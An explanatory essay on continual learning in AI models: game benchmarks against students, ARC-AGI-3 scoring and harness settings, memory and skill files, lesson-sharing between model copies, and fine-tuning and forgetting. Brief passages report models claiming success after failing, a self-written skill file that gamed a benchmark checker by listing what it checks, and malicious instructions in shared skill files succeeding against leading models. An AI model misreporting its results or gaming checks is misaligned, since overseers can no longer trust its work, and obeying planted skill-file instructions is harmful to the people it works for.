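*Models without a named harness ran in OpenCode.*

One of Li and colleagues' main findings, shown in the first row, is that the best people reach higher peaks than any model. But they chose the best person for each game afterwards, using the same peak score they report. The 84.3 is the average score of twenty winners, who may be twenty different students, each the best of 21 to 30. A model's figure is an average over its runs, with no selection of the best, so runs that peaked at 40, 60 and 80 count as 60. A comparable figure for a model would require running it 25 times on each game and keeping the best run.

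If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 25 people scores on average about two standard deviations above the mean. A standard deviation of roughly 20 points among the students would therefore account for the whole gap between their mean of 43.6 and the best students' 84.3. That spread surely reflects both skill and luck, but the top score in each game doesn't show how much of each. The best students' lead over the models is also small. They are 2.5 points ahead of Opus 5's Max in Claude Code, which varied by about 4 points between sets of trials.

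The fairer comparison is with the average of all participants, which appears only in an appendix, and it gives the opposite result. Ten of the eleven models have a higher Max and a higher Mean in these games than the average student. Nine also have a steeper learning slope, contrary to the usual picture in which the model starts ahead but the person improves faster.

The students may not have been trying as hard as an employee would. In one game, the player tests an unknown machine and then predicts its outputs. The two most successful students each ran 40 tests in one of the first two episodes but no more than one in either of the last two. The models' effort did not fade, and they could write programs to work out the hidden rule, which the students could not. Five or ten episodes is also closer to a long afternoon of work than to six months, so the test would miss any advantage the bookkeeper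 gets from what she still remembers months later.

Li and colleagues also compared how the top three students and six versions of Opus 5 played the games that stay the same from one episode to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between action sequences in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the model, so the students varied their play more. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time, against 22% for the model. The students' figure is based on only 39 drops, and the difference could easily be chance. It does fit some of the individual records. In a game about fusing gems, Opus 5 concluded after a failed attempt that the more valuable stones could not be made, and kept repeating the recipes it already had.

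### What to carry from one attempt to the next

The six methods tested with Opus 5 differed in what the model kept between episodes. Li and colleagues also tried them with Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini, and the table gives the average over the three models.

| Method | What the model gets in the next episode | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | short lessons it wrote after each episode | 60.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
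| EvoTest | a rewritten prompt and a helper program | 58.7 | 43.7 | 6.2 | 1.71 |
| Memory | the full record of earlier episodes | 57.6 | 44.5 | 11.4 | 3.04 |
| ReasoningBank | a bank of reusable lessons | 57.3 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 1.82 |
| Naive | nothing | 52.3 | 33.0 | −1.6 | −0.10 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | step-by-step routines from successful episodes | 51.3 | 34.6 | 0.8 | 0.02 |

The model in the Naive row gets nothing from earlier episodes, and it doesn't improve at all. This result is a direct check on the account of the cache at the start of this section.

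The plain record leads on three of the four measures, though with Opus 5, EvoTest had the higher Max and Mean. Li and colleagues think that summaries can turn a half-understood event into a firm rule, while the full record lets the model reconsider. In one run of the gem game under EvoTest, the model tried a single fusion, jade with opal, which failed. The prompt for the fifth episode then prohibited all fusions of that kind or the next, including many that the model had not tried. The score had already levelled off in the third episode at 83 out of a possible 791, and it stayed there. Patel complains of much the same failure in session summaries.

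Keeping the full record was expensive, though, because the software sent the history again with every action. Opus 5 processed 3.5 million tokens per episode this way, at a cost of about $3.09. In OpenCode, the same model scored higher than with any of the six methods and cost $2.57, and in Claude Code it scored higher still for $0.65. For GPT-5.6 Sol, moving from OpenCode to Codex raised Max from 57.0 to 74.3, more than the difference between most neighbouring models in the table. The paper's explanation is that developers train their models in their own harnesses and fit the harnesses to the models. OpenCode lets the model decide when to reread earlier feedback or run a calculation, whereas the six methods follow preset steps.

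### When the surface changes

In ten of the twenty games, the menus, guests or bosses are new in each episode, but the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues also ran a version of these games in which nothing changed, and compared the two versions' learning slopes over ten episodes.

| Model | Slope, same game each time | Slope, new surface each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
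| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game repeated, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the game didn't repeat. Much of what it had learned was evidently specific to the episode, such as which actions each boss rewarded. In the tenth episode of the promotion game, Opus 5 used a link it had found earlier between the objects on a boss's desk and the actions that boss would reward, and reached the maximum of 137 points. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini used a cruder strategy in three of the five episodes, serving the first dish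 on the menu at every banquet although the menu kept changing.

This is a small-scale example of Sutskever's worry about generalization, that a model can learn about the owner's car and then get the motorbike wrong. The results suggest that the worry applies strongly to some current models and hardly at all to others. Whether people would lose less performance is unknown, because only the models played both versions.

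### Counting moves against people

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. He defines intelligence as the efficient acquisition of skill, and ARC-AGI-3 measures that efficiency by counting moves. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a few keys, an undo and a click. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

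The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, sets out how it scores a model against people. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps the game only if at least two of them finish every level. For each level it ranks the people who finished by the number of actions they took and uses the one in the middle, or just above it, as the human standard, h. A model that takes a actions gets

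level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

and nothing for a level that it doesn't finish. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model gets 25%. Later levels count for more: in a game of five levels, the first carries a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count. To save money, the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

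Squaring lowers scores more than many readers assume. A model that finished every level of every game in twice the human number of moves would score 25%. One that did so on the first three of five levels and then got stuck would score 10%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, read a score of 7.8% as a pass rate, taking it to mean that the model solves fewer than one game in ten. The claim that people solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people in ten solved each one. The human standard leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is higher than what an average visitor would manage, though much less selective than the best of 25 students.

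Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In March the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to Alberto. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

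### Why one model got two scores

The two results differ because of what the model could retain from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained this five weeks earlier. The company had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle an open problem in mathematics and still do badly at puzzle games. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) describes the two causes OpenAI found. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not its reasons for those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, and these could include the moves that had revealed the rules.

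OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of dropping messages, used compaction, in which the model condenses old material to make room. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Both scores are from the public demonstration games, which are easier than the private ones, so they do not show that Sol had overtaken Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the private games.

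ARC Prize used a bare harness because gains from a custom one can reflect its designers' work more than the model's ability. In its early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet still accepted OpenAI's two settings, because OpenAI had not made them for this test and any customer can switch them on.

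ARC Prize therefore published results for GPT-6 Astra with both set-ups. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model thinks, so the rows of this table are a better comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
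|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The model did almost equally well at every thinking setting when its reasoning was preserved. Without that reasoning, extra thinking helped a great deal, probably because the model had to work the game out again at each move. A bookkeeper who kept her ledger but forgot every few minutes why she had made the last entry would also spend paid time working it out again.

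Constantin's title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026), seems only half right, because the Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games and preserves the model's own thinking. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a logical shorthand it invented as it went, and that it needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That is fast learning, although it lasts only as long as the game. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave the same two figures at the end of October. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the launch results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cover professional work, law and programming, not ARC-AGI-3.

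Some of the rise may come from preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this probably happened with the two earlier versions of the test. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour names for ARC's number codes although nobody had told it what they were. Opus 5 was the first Claude model whose developers could have known the third version's format during training. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can hardly have learned them during the game. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

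## Keeping lessons in notes and skill files, and sharing them between copies

What a model learns in one session can be saved as text for the next. A note usually stores a fact, such as a supplier's habit of sending everything twice, while a skill file stores a procedure, such as how to close the month's accounts. A skill file is normally a folder with a page or two of instructions, and sometimes scripts, templates or reference sheets.

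At the start of a task, the harness shows the model only the name and short description of each skill file, and the model opens the ones that look relevant. So even fifty files take up little of the context window until the model opens one. The format has spread quickly. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skill files in public collections, most of them less than a year old.

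### From one attempt to the next

Suppose the model books a month of payments and the owner corrects four of them. Software records what the model did and what the owner changed. Another model reads the record, writes down a lesson and stores it. When the next month's payments arrive, a search has to find the lesson and the bookkeeping model has to apply it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) that a fault at one stage often causes trouble at a later one. For example, a search is less likely to find an incomplete file.

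A model can't learn the right lesson from an attempt if it misjudges how the attempt went, and models sometimes report success when they have failed. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep, that guards against this. It stores the model's own report separately from any confirmation by a tool, a person or an outside system, and writes new skill files only from confirmed successes. This works well when the task is to balance a ledger, but no program can confirm that the fuel went into the van and not the car, so the owner would still have to check that.

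A correct record can also produce a wrong lesson. In one of Zep's tests, one task concerned things a user had "liked and downloaded", and another, nearly identical, concerned things "liked or downloaded". The software merged the two into one file with one rule, and two of the test set-ups then did worse on these tasks than they had with no files.

*SkillsBench* reports a similar case. A model wrote a skill file for calculating the mass of a scanned object and included a warning, based on a guess, that the coordinates were in millimetres. In two later runs, the model used the file's script without checking the units and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the guess was more reasonable than it first appeared.

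The store's designer also has to decide how much to keep. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of compromises between full records and short summaries. MemoryBank lets old entries fade along a curve based on human forgetting. MemGPT moves text between the context window and an outside store, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. HyMem keeps both summaries and raw records, which seems sensible given how well raw records did in Learn2Play Bench.

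### Finding the right file, and noticing when it is out of date

Finding the right skill file gets harder as the collection grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first told models to load the right skill files, then let them choose, and then added irrelevant files from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially over these three steps, although the right files were available throughout. Extra files use up room in the context window, and they can also be chosen by mistake. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research on larger libraries in which this caused some of the failures.

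Zep's search tries to favour files that have worked before. It multiplies how well a file's description matches the request by a weight:

w = (k·n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate attempts that support the file, t is the number of later uses with a confirmed result, and s is how many of those succeeded. The original evidence counts as much as k later uses. If k is 4, a file based on one attempt starts with a weight of 0.5, which rises to 0.75 if the first four later uses all succeed and falls to 0.25 if they all fail.

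The formula counts old and new results equally, so a file's weight falls slowly when a procedure changes. If a file has worked 24 times in a row, its weight is 0.93. If the bookkeeper's firm then switches banks and the file fails four times in a row on the new bank's statements, its weight is still 0.81. Chalef and colleagues add a separate safeguard. When the software records a conflict between a file and new evidence, it removes the file from search until the conflict is resolved. But somebody has to confirm the new results first, and a file for a quarterly tax return might be wrong for three months before anyone uses it.

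Some know-how never gets written into notes or skill files. Zhou and colleagues are fairly hopeful that experts can write down what they know, citing doctors who turn diagnostic experience into written treatment procedures. They admit that experts write such files slowly and that the files are hard to maintain. A skill file can also include examples, so the biologist could add labelled pictures of macrophages to her instructions. But the support agents' assistant picked up its tacit habits from far more conversations than a model could reread before each reply.

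One remedy for bad lessons is to test each one before keeping it. Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillMaster*, train a small model to write and revise its own skill files, and try every change on four related tasks. A failed task scores 0. A successful one scores 1 plus the share of the allowed steps that the model did not use, so finishing in 20 steps out of 50 scores 1.6. The value of the change is

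average change in score + 0.3 × (tasks improved − tasks worsened) / 4

and the training software keeps the change only if this is above zero. Suppose one task used to fail and now succeeds in 20 steps, which adds 1.6. A second gains 0.1 by finishing slightly sooner, a third stays the same, and a fourth loses 0.2. The average change is 0.375 and the second term adds 0.075, so the change is worth 0.45 and the file stays. An office could do the same only if it had old cases with known answers that it could run again. The method also stops checking once training ends, and from then on the model keeps whatever it writes.

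The same researchers compared several memory methods on a small model without training its weights. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the model solved 31% of the tasks when it only reasoned before each action. Reflexion, in which the model writes lessons for itself, raised this to 43%, and ExpeL, which draws general rules from successes and failures, raised it to 46%. In a simulated online shop, the model succeeded 20% of the time with reasoning alone and 29% with Reflexion, but only 2% to 11% with the four other memory methods. The methods differ in more than memory, and larger models may use notes better, but a memory system can make a model perform worse.

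### Files that people wrote and files that models wrote

*SkillsBench* has 87 tasks, ranging from analysing company filings to detecting network intrusions. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with skill files that people wrote for that general kind of work. Li, Liu and colleagues checked that the files did not contain answers, then tested 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the files. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved by between 4 and 26 percentage points.

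The gain was largest in natural science (29 points) and smallest in mathematics (10) and software (12). The researchers think models already know more about those two fields from training. Finance tasks went from 19% to 33%. Longer instructions did not help more. The longest documents added less than one point, although only five tasks had them. The files lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed.

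For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own files.

| Model and harness | No skill files | Model's own files | People's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with files they had written themselves than with none. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the harm seems to depend on the set-up. When the researchers read twelve runs in detail, they found that the model had never opened the files in ten of them. In another case, the model produced a correct result while preparing its file, but the run ended before it submitted anything. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, because the file listed the exact items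 the checker would look for.

This is a harsh test of whether models can write down what they have learned, because the researchers told the model to study the task and write instructions without solving it. The model therefore had no experience of the task, whereas the human authors had done such work before. A new bookkeeper asked to write the firm's manual on her first morning would probably not write a good one either. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the model writes these files for one known task and uses them at once, so the result doesn't show how well models can build a library for tasks they haven't seen yet.

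Models do much better when they can test their skill files. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Luna read the records of failed runs, revised the skill file, tested the new version and passed it to a separate reviewer, writing up to four versions of each file. On 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks, Luna passed 60.7% with the resulting files and 56.4% with files written by people. Part of the lead came from letting the model improve its own instructions for revising files. Without that step it scored 55.9%, about level with the human files. The comparison suggests that the poor results in the table had more to do with missing feedback than with who wrote the files. It doesn't show that models write better manuals than experts, because the people had no chance to revise their files after scored trials.

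### A strong model that teaches cheaper ones

*Learning by Doing* tests whether one model's experience can help another. Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, attempt every task in three benchmarks. Zep's software turned Opus's confirmed successes into skill files. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the files. Zep was testing its own product, but it published the losses along with the gains.

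The banking benchmark, τ³-bench, has 97 tasks in which the model serves a simulated customer and has to look up the bank's procedures. AppWorld has 147 tasks that the model solves by writing code for simulated apps. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 625 office tasks, such as managing calendars, email and staff records under written policies. The table compares using the files with letting the model reason for longer, the other obvious way to improve a cheap model's results.

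| Benchmark | Model | Low effort, no files | Low effort, files | Highest effort, no files | Highest effort, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-6 Luna | 13.1% | 21.6% | 38.9% | 44.1% |
| Banking | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.1% | 28.9% | 43.3% | 51.8% |
| Banking | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.0% | 50.8% | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| AppWorld | GPT-6 Luna | 68.5% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 96.6% |
| AppWorld | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
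| AppWorld | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.7% | 97.3% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | GPT-6 Luna | 27.7% | 37.9% | 33.3% | 42.5% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33.9% | 45.3% | 35.8% | 47.2% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.3% | 56.8% | 49.9% | 58.3% |

The files raised scores in all 26 comparisons, including those at medium effort, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. In six of the nine pairings of model and benchmark, a model with files at low effort beat the same model without files at its highest effort. The exceptions were Luna on AppWorld, and Luna and Haiku on banking, where longer reasoning raised scores by more than 20 points. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, longer reasoning added less than six points for any model, perhaps because a model can't work out an office's written policies by reasoning alone. Every model also did better with the files at its highest effort, so the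 files add to the gains from longer reasoning.

Most of the gain came from repeating tasks that the teacher had already solved. The files added 17 points on the 40 banking tasks that Opus 5.5 passed in all four attempts, but only 0.6 on the 30 that it never passed, which could easily be chance. Many AppWorld tasks are variants of one another with different names and numbers. The gain was 6 to 22 points where the files drew on the teacher's success at that exact variant, but the other variants hardly gained, with one exception. Sutskever complains about this kind of weak transfer. Results were slightly better on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where tasks that the teacher had failed still gained 2 to 6 points, presumably from files about other tasks.

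A separate ALFWorld experiment tested transfer directly by having a small model, Qwen3-8B, learn from its own attempts in some rooms and then play in new ones. The benefit of skill files depended heavily on the worked example in the prompt. When every task came with the same example, relevant or not, the files raised the success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When each task came with an example of its own type, the model succeeded 74.6% of the time without files and 82.8% with them. One example of the right type therefore helped about as much as the files that Zep's software had distilled from 204 attempts. An owner may get most of the benefit of a manual on refunds by showing the model one correctly booked refund.

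These results describe a single step, from no files to a finished set. Chalef and colleagues did not test whether the files would keep improving over months of work. In the main experiments, the test software listed the available files in the prompt instead of using Zep's search, so those experiments do not show whether the ranking by past success works.

### One lesson for every copy

A model's lessons are much easier to pass on than a person's. When a bookkeeper leaves, her successor has to learn the job. A skill file costs almost nothing to copy, and files based on an Anthropic model's work helped models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. A model may need a hundred times as many examples as a person, but it needs them only once for every copy to have the skill, so someone who wants to replace many workers might not care whether it learns less efficiently.

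Teaching the model is cheaper than training people when the number of posts is above F/c, where F is the fixed cost of teaching the model and c is the cost of training one employee. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $600,000 on collecting examples of a certain kind of bookkeeping, paying experts to check the files and testing the result. If a new bookkeeper costs $15,000 in supervision and slow work before she is fully useful, the break-even point is 600,000/15,000 = 40 posts.

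This assumes that one lesson fits every office and lasts as long as an employee stays. A more realistic formula is

posts needed = F / (h·c − v)

where v is the cost of teaching the model what is peculiar to each office, and h is the number of new employees whose training the lesson replaces in each post before it goes out of date.

| Situation | h | v | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lesson fits every office | 1 | $0 | 40 |
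| Each office needs some teaching of its own | 1 | $5,000 | 60 |
| Each office needs a lot of teaching of its own | 1 | $12,000 | 200 |
| The lesson lasts twice as long as an employee stays | 2 | $5,000 | 24 |
| The lesson lasts half as long as an employee stays | 0.5 | $5,000 | 240 |

The last row slightly understates the case for the model, because employees also need some retraining when the rules change. The sums cover only the cost of teaching, and assume that the model and the bookkeeper end up equally good and equally cheap to run. A rare skill may not have enough posts to make teaching the model cheaper. If only twelve laboratories in the world need a certain way of reading slides, and training a person for it also costs $15,000, the developer would have to teach the model for less than $180,000. If local teaching costs as much as training an employee (h = 1), teaching the model costs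 more however many posts there are.

The Pennsylvania surgeons gained almost nothing at one hospital from practice at another, which suggests that local knowledge can matter a great deal even in highly standardized work. Most of what the bookkeeper learns in six months is probably local too. For example, a copy of the model at another firm has no use for the fact that this owner pays for two vehicles with one card.

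A customer may not allow a lesson to be shared, even when it would be useful elsewhere. Zep's service keeps each deployed agent's files separate by default. A person can copy a file to another agent only within the same organisation or application, and the receiving side applies its own checks. The software also replaces names and account numbers with placeholders. An accounting provider with thousands of clients could not tell one client what it had learned about a supplier from another client's books. It could pass on the general advice that some suppliers send invoices twice, but a general-purpose model has very likely read that already.

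The lessons worth sharing are therefore those that are neither secret nor common knowledge, such as how a widely used accounting program handles refunds after an update. There are surely many of these, and a developer that sees thousands of offices would find them sooner than any one bookkeeper. But sharing also spreads errors and attacks. Chalef and colleagues cite one study in which malicious instructions in skill files worked on leading models up to 80% of the time, and another that found 157 malicious files among 98,380 public ones.

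### What happens when models choose whom to copy

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested whether models learn more when they can see one another's work. They compared groups whose members could copy each other to groups of the same size whose members worked alone, and counted every token the members used.

In their simpler experiment, ten copies of a model each spent 100 rounds choosing among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, a copy could look at what another had picked and earned, but thinking about whom to watch used up tokens it needed for its own choice. A simple hand-written algorithm earned more when it could watch others. None of the three small open models did clearly better with watching than alone for the same number of tokens, and one, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about half as much reward per token as it did alone.

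When a copy of GPT-OSS adopted another copy's option, that option was better than anything it had found itself 93% of the time. But once good options were visible, the group stopped looking for better ones. A second model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes deliberated for so long that it ran out of tokens, and it completed only 81% of its turns in a group, compared with 98% alone. Forcing the copies to explore fixed the first problem and reserving tokens for the choice fixed the second, but working in a group still gave no reliable advantage over working alone.

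In the second experiment, five copies of a model wrote and revised skill files with instructions for tasks whose answers must meet several conditions at once, such as a set length and format. They learned from 100 examples over 49 rounds, and the researchers then tested their files on 200 new ones. For the same number of tokens, copying one another's files raised accuracy by 0.1 points for GPT-OSS-120B and by 1.0 point for GLM-5.3-Flash, and neither gain was statistically significant. But with copying, GLM found useful files sooner, and GPT-OSS used a third fewer tokens to learn. GPT-OSS's five final files usually all descended from a single early revision, whereas copies working alone ended with nearly five independent lines of revisions.

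This result is evidence against the idea that models will pool their discoveries well if left to share on their own. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a developer could collect lessons centrally, test them and send the best to every copy. All five copies also learned from the same 100 examples, so copying a file never gave them experience they lacked. Bookkeeping models in five different firms would each see cases that the others had not. Copies can also share more effectively if they spread out their looks at each other's files. When Jha and colleagues gave each GLM copy exactly four looks, final accuracy was 2.4 points higher if the looks were spread over the whole run than if they were all used in the first ten rounds, because the later looks came after the other copies had produced something worth copying.

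## Putting lessons into the model's weights

Notes and skill files leave the model itself unchanged, so it has to find and reread each lesson every time it needs one. Fine-tuning avoids this by changing the weights. The training software first measures how wrong the model's answers are, a number called the loss. It then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and the software moves every weight a small step against its slope:

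new weights = old weights − η·g_new

Here g_new is the gradient for the new lesson, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Every task uses the same weights, so the step also changes how well the model does everything else. The loss on an old task changes by about

−η·(g_old · g_new)

The dot product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, the old task's gradient is (2, 1) and η is 0.1.

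| New lesson | Its gradient | Dot product | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the old task | (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Unrelated | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Helps the old task | (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Training a model to spot duplicate invoices would probably also help it spot duplicate receipts. Training it on the books of a client that records laptops as equipment might undo what it learned from a client that records them as office costs. One conflicting training step does little harm, but thousands can ruin the model's performance on the old task, which is how catastrophic forgetting happens.

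The estimate holds only for small steps. After thorough training on the old task, g_old is close to zero, so the first small changes to the weights do hardly any damage. The damage then grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, and much faster for some weights than for others.

### What each remedy costs

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, as researchers did with the penguin. With equal parts of the old task and the conflicting lesson, the average gradient in the example is (0.5, 1). The old loss then falls by 0.2 instead of rising by 0.1, but the new loss falls by only 0.05, a quarter as much as before. Replay also requires the old data, which a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model rarely has.

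Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, doesn't need the old data once the new training begins. IBM describes it as one of the best-known ways of limiting how far important weights can shift. It adds a penalty to the new lesson's loss:

loss = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σ F_i·(θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures the weight's importance. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's answers on the old task, so it is large when a small change in the weight would alter those answers a lot. Suppose λ is 1 and the new lesson's loss is ½(θ_i − 1)² for each of two weights that start at 0, so that without a penalty both would move to 1. A weight with importance 9 stops at 0.1, while one with importance 0.25 gets to 0.8. The method stores two extra numbers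 for every weight, which for Llama 3.1 70B means about 280 GB on top of the original 140 GB. It also treats each weight separately, although the damage may depend on several changing together.

A developer can instead penalize changes in the model's answers. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability. If the original model gave two possible answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, a shift to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.04, and a shift to 50% and 50% gives 0.37. The developer has to keep the original model running for comparison, and the penalty makes it harder to teach any lesson that calls for very different answers.

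Low-rank adapters leave the original weights alone and add a few new ones. A large table of weights W becomes W + B·A, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and B is 16 columns wide, the adapter has 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% of the 67 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place, the model may do worse at other things. Transformer reports that adapters work for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

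### Training on the model's own attempts

The examples a model trains on also affect how much it forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy answers that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own scored attempts.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained many copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, some by reinforcement learning and others by supervised training. They then tested the copies on unrelated benchmarks. The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task while their scores on those benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised copies reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

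A copy's drift from the original model, measured as KL divergence on the new task alone, largely predicted how much it forgot. Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images and 71% in the language models. A developer can therefore estimate the damage without testing every old ability. Reinforcement learning causes little drift because it strengthens answers that the model already gives fairly often. When the researchers wrote the toy task's supervised labels to be as close as possible to the original model's behaviour, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

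Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025). The difference mostly remained when they removed the KL penalty that developers often add to reinforcement learning, so the penalty was not the main cause. Models also forgot much less in supervised training if they wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less computation than doing so at every step.

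Average scores can hide losses, because a model may forget one fact while it learns another. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon (2025) counted the questions that models got right before a stage of training and wrong after it. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Merging the weights of different models, a popular remedy that takes little compute, did not reliably reduce it.

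Reinforcement learning needs a score, but the owner of a small firm is more likely to provide corrected examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use such examples to train the model on its own attempts. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question and writes an answer. A second copy, the teacher, sees the question and a worked example. At each token of the student's answer, the software shifts the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. This is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to answer as it would if a particular text were in its prompt.

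A model with 7 billion weights learned three skills in turn through self-distillation and kept each one while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill faded as soon as training moved on. Self-distillation took 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and about four times as long. Its success also depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but scored 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion.

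Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, got a much less encouraging result with a related method, in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. Self-distillation initially raised its mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. The model trained by reinforcement learning finished above its starting level in every category.

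The paper's explanation is that a teacher model that corrects every token also passes on its own mistakes and habits of phrasing. If the software keeps updating the teacher from the student, the two copies reinforce each other's errors. Updating the teacher quickly made the model collapse after the third subject. In a separate test on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only occasionally repaired most of the damage.

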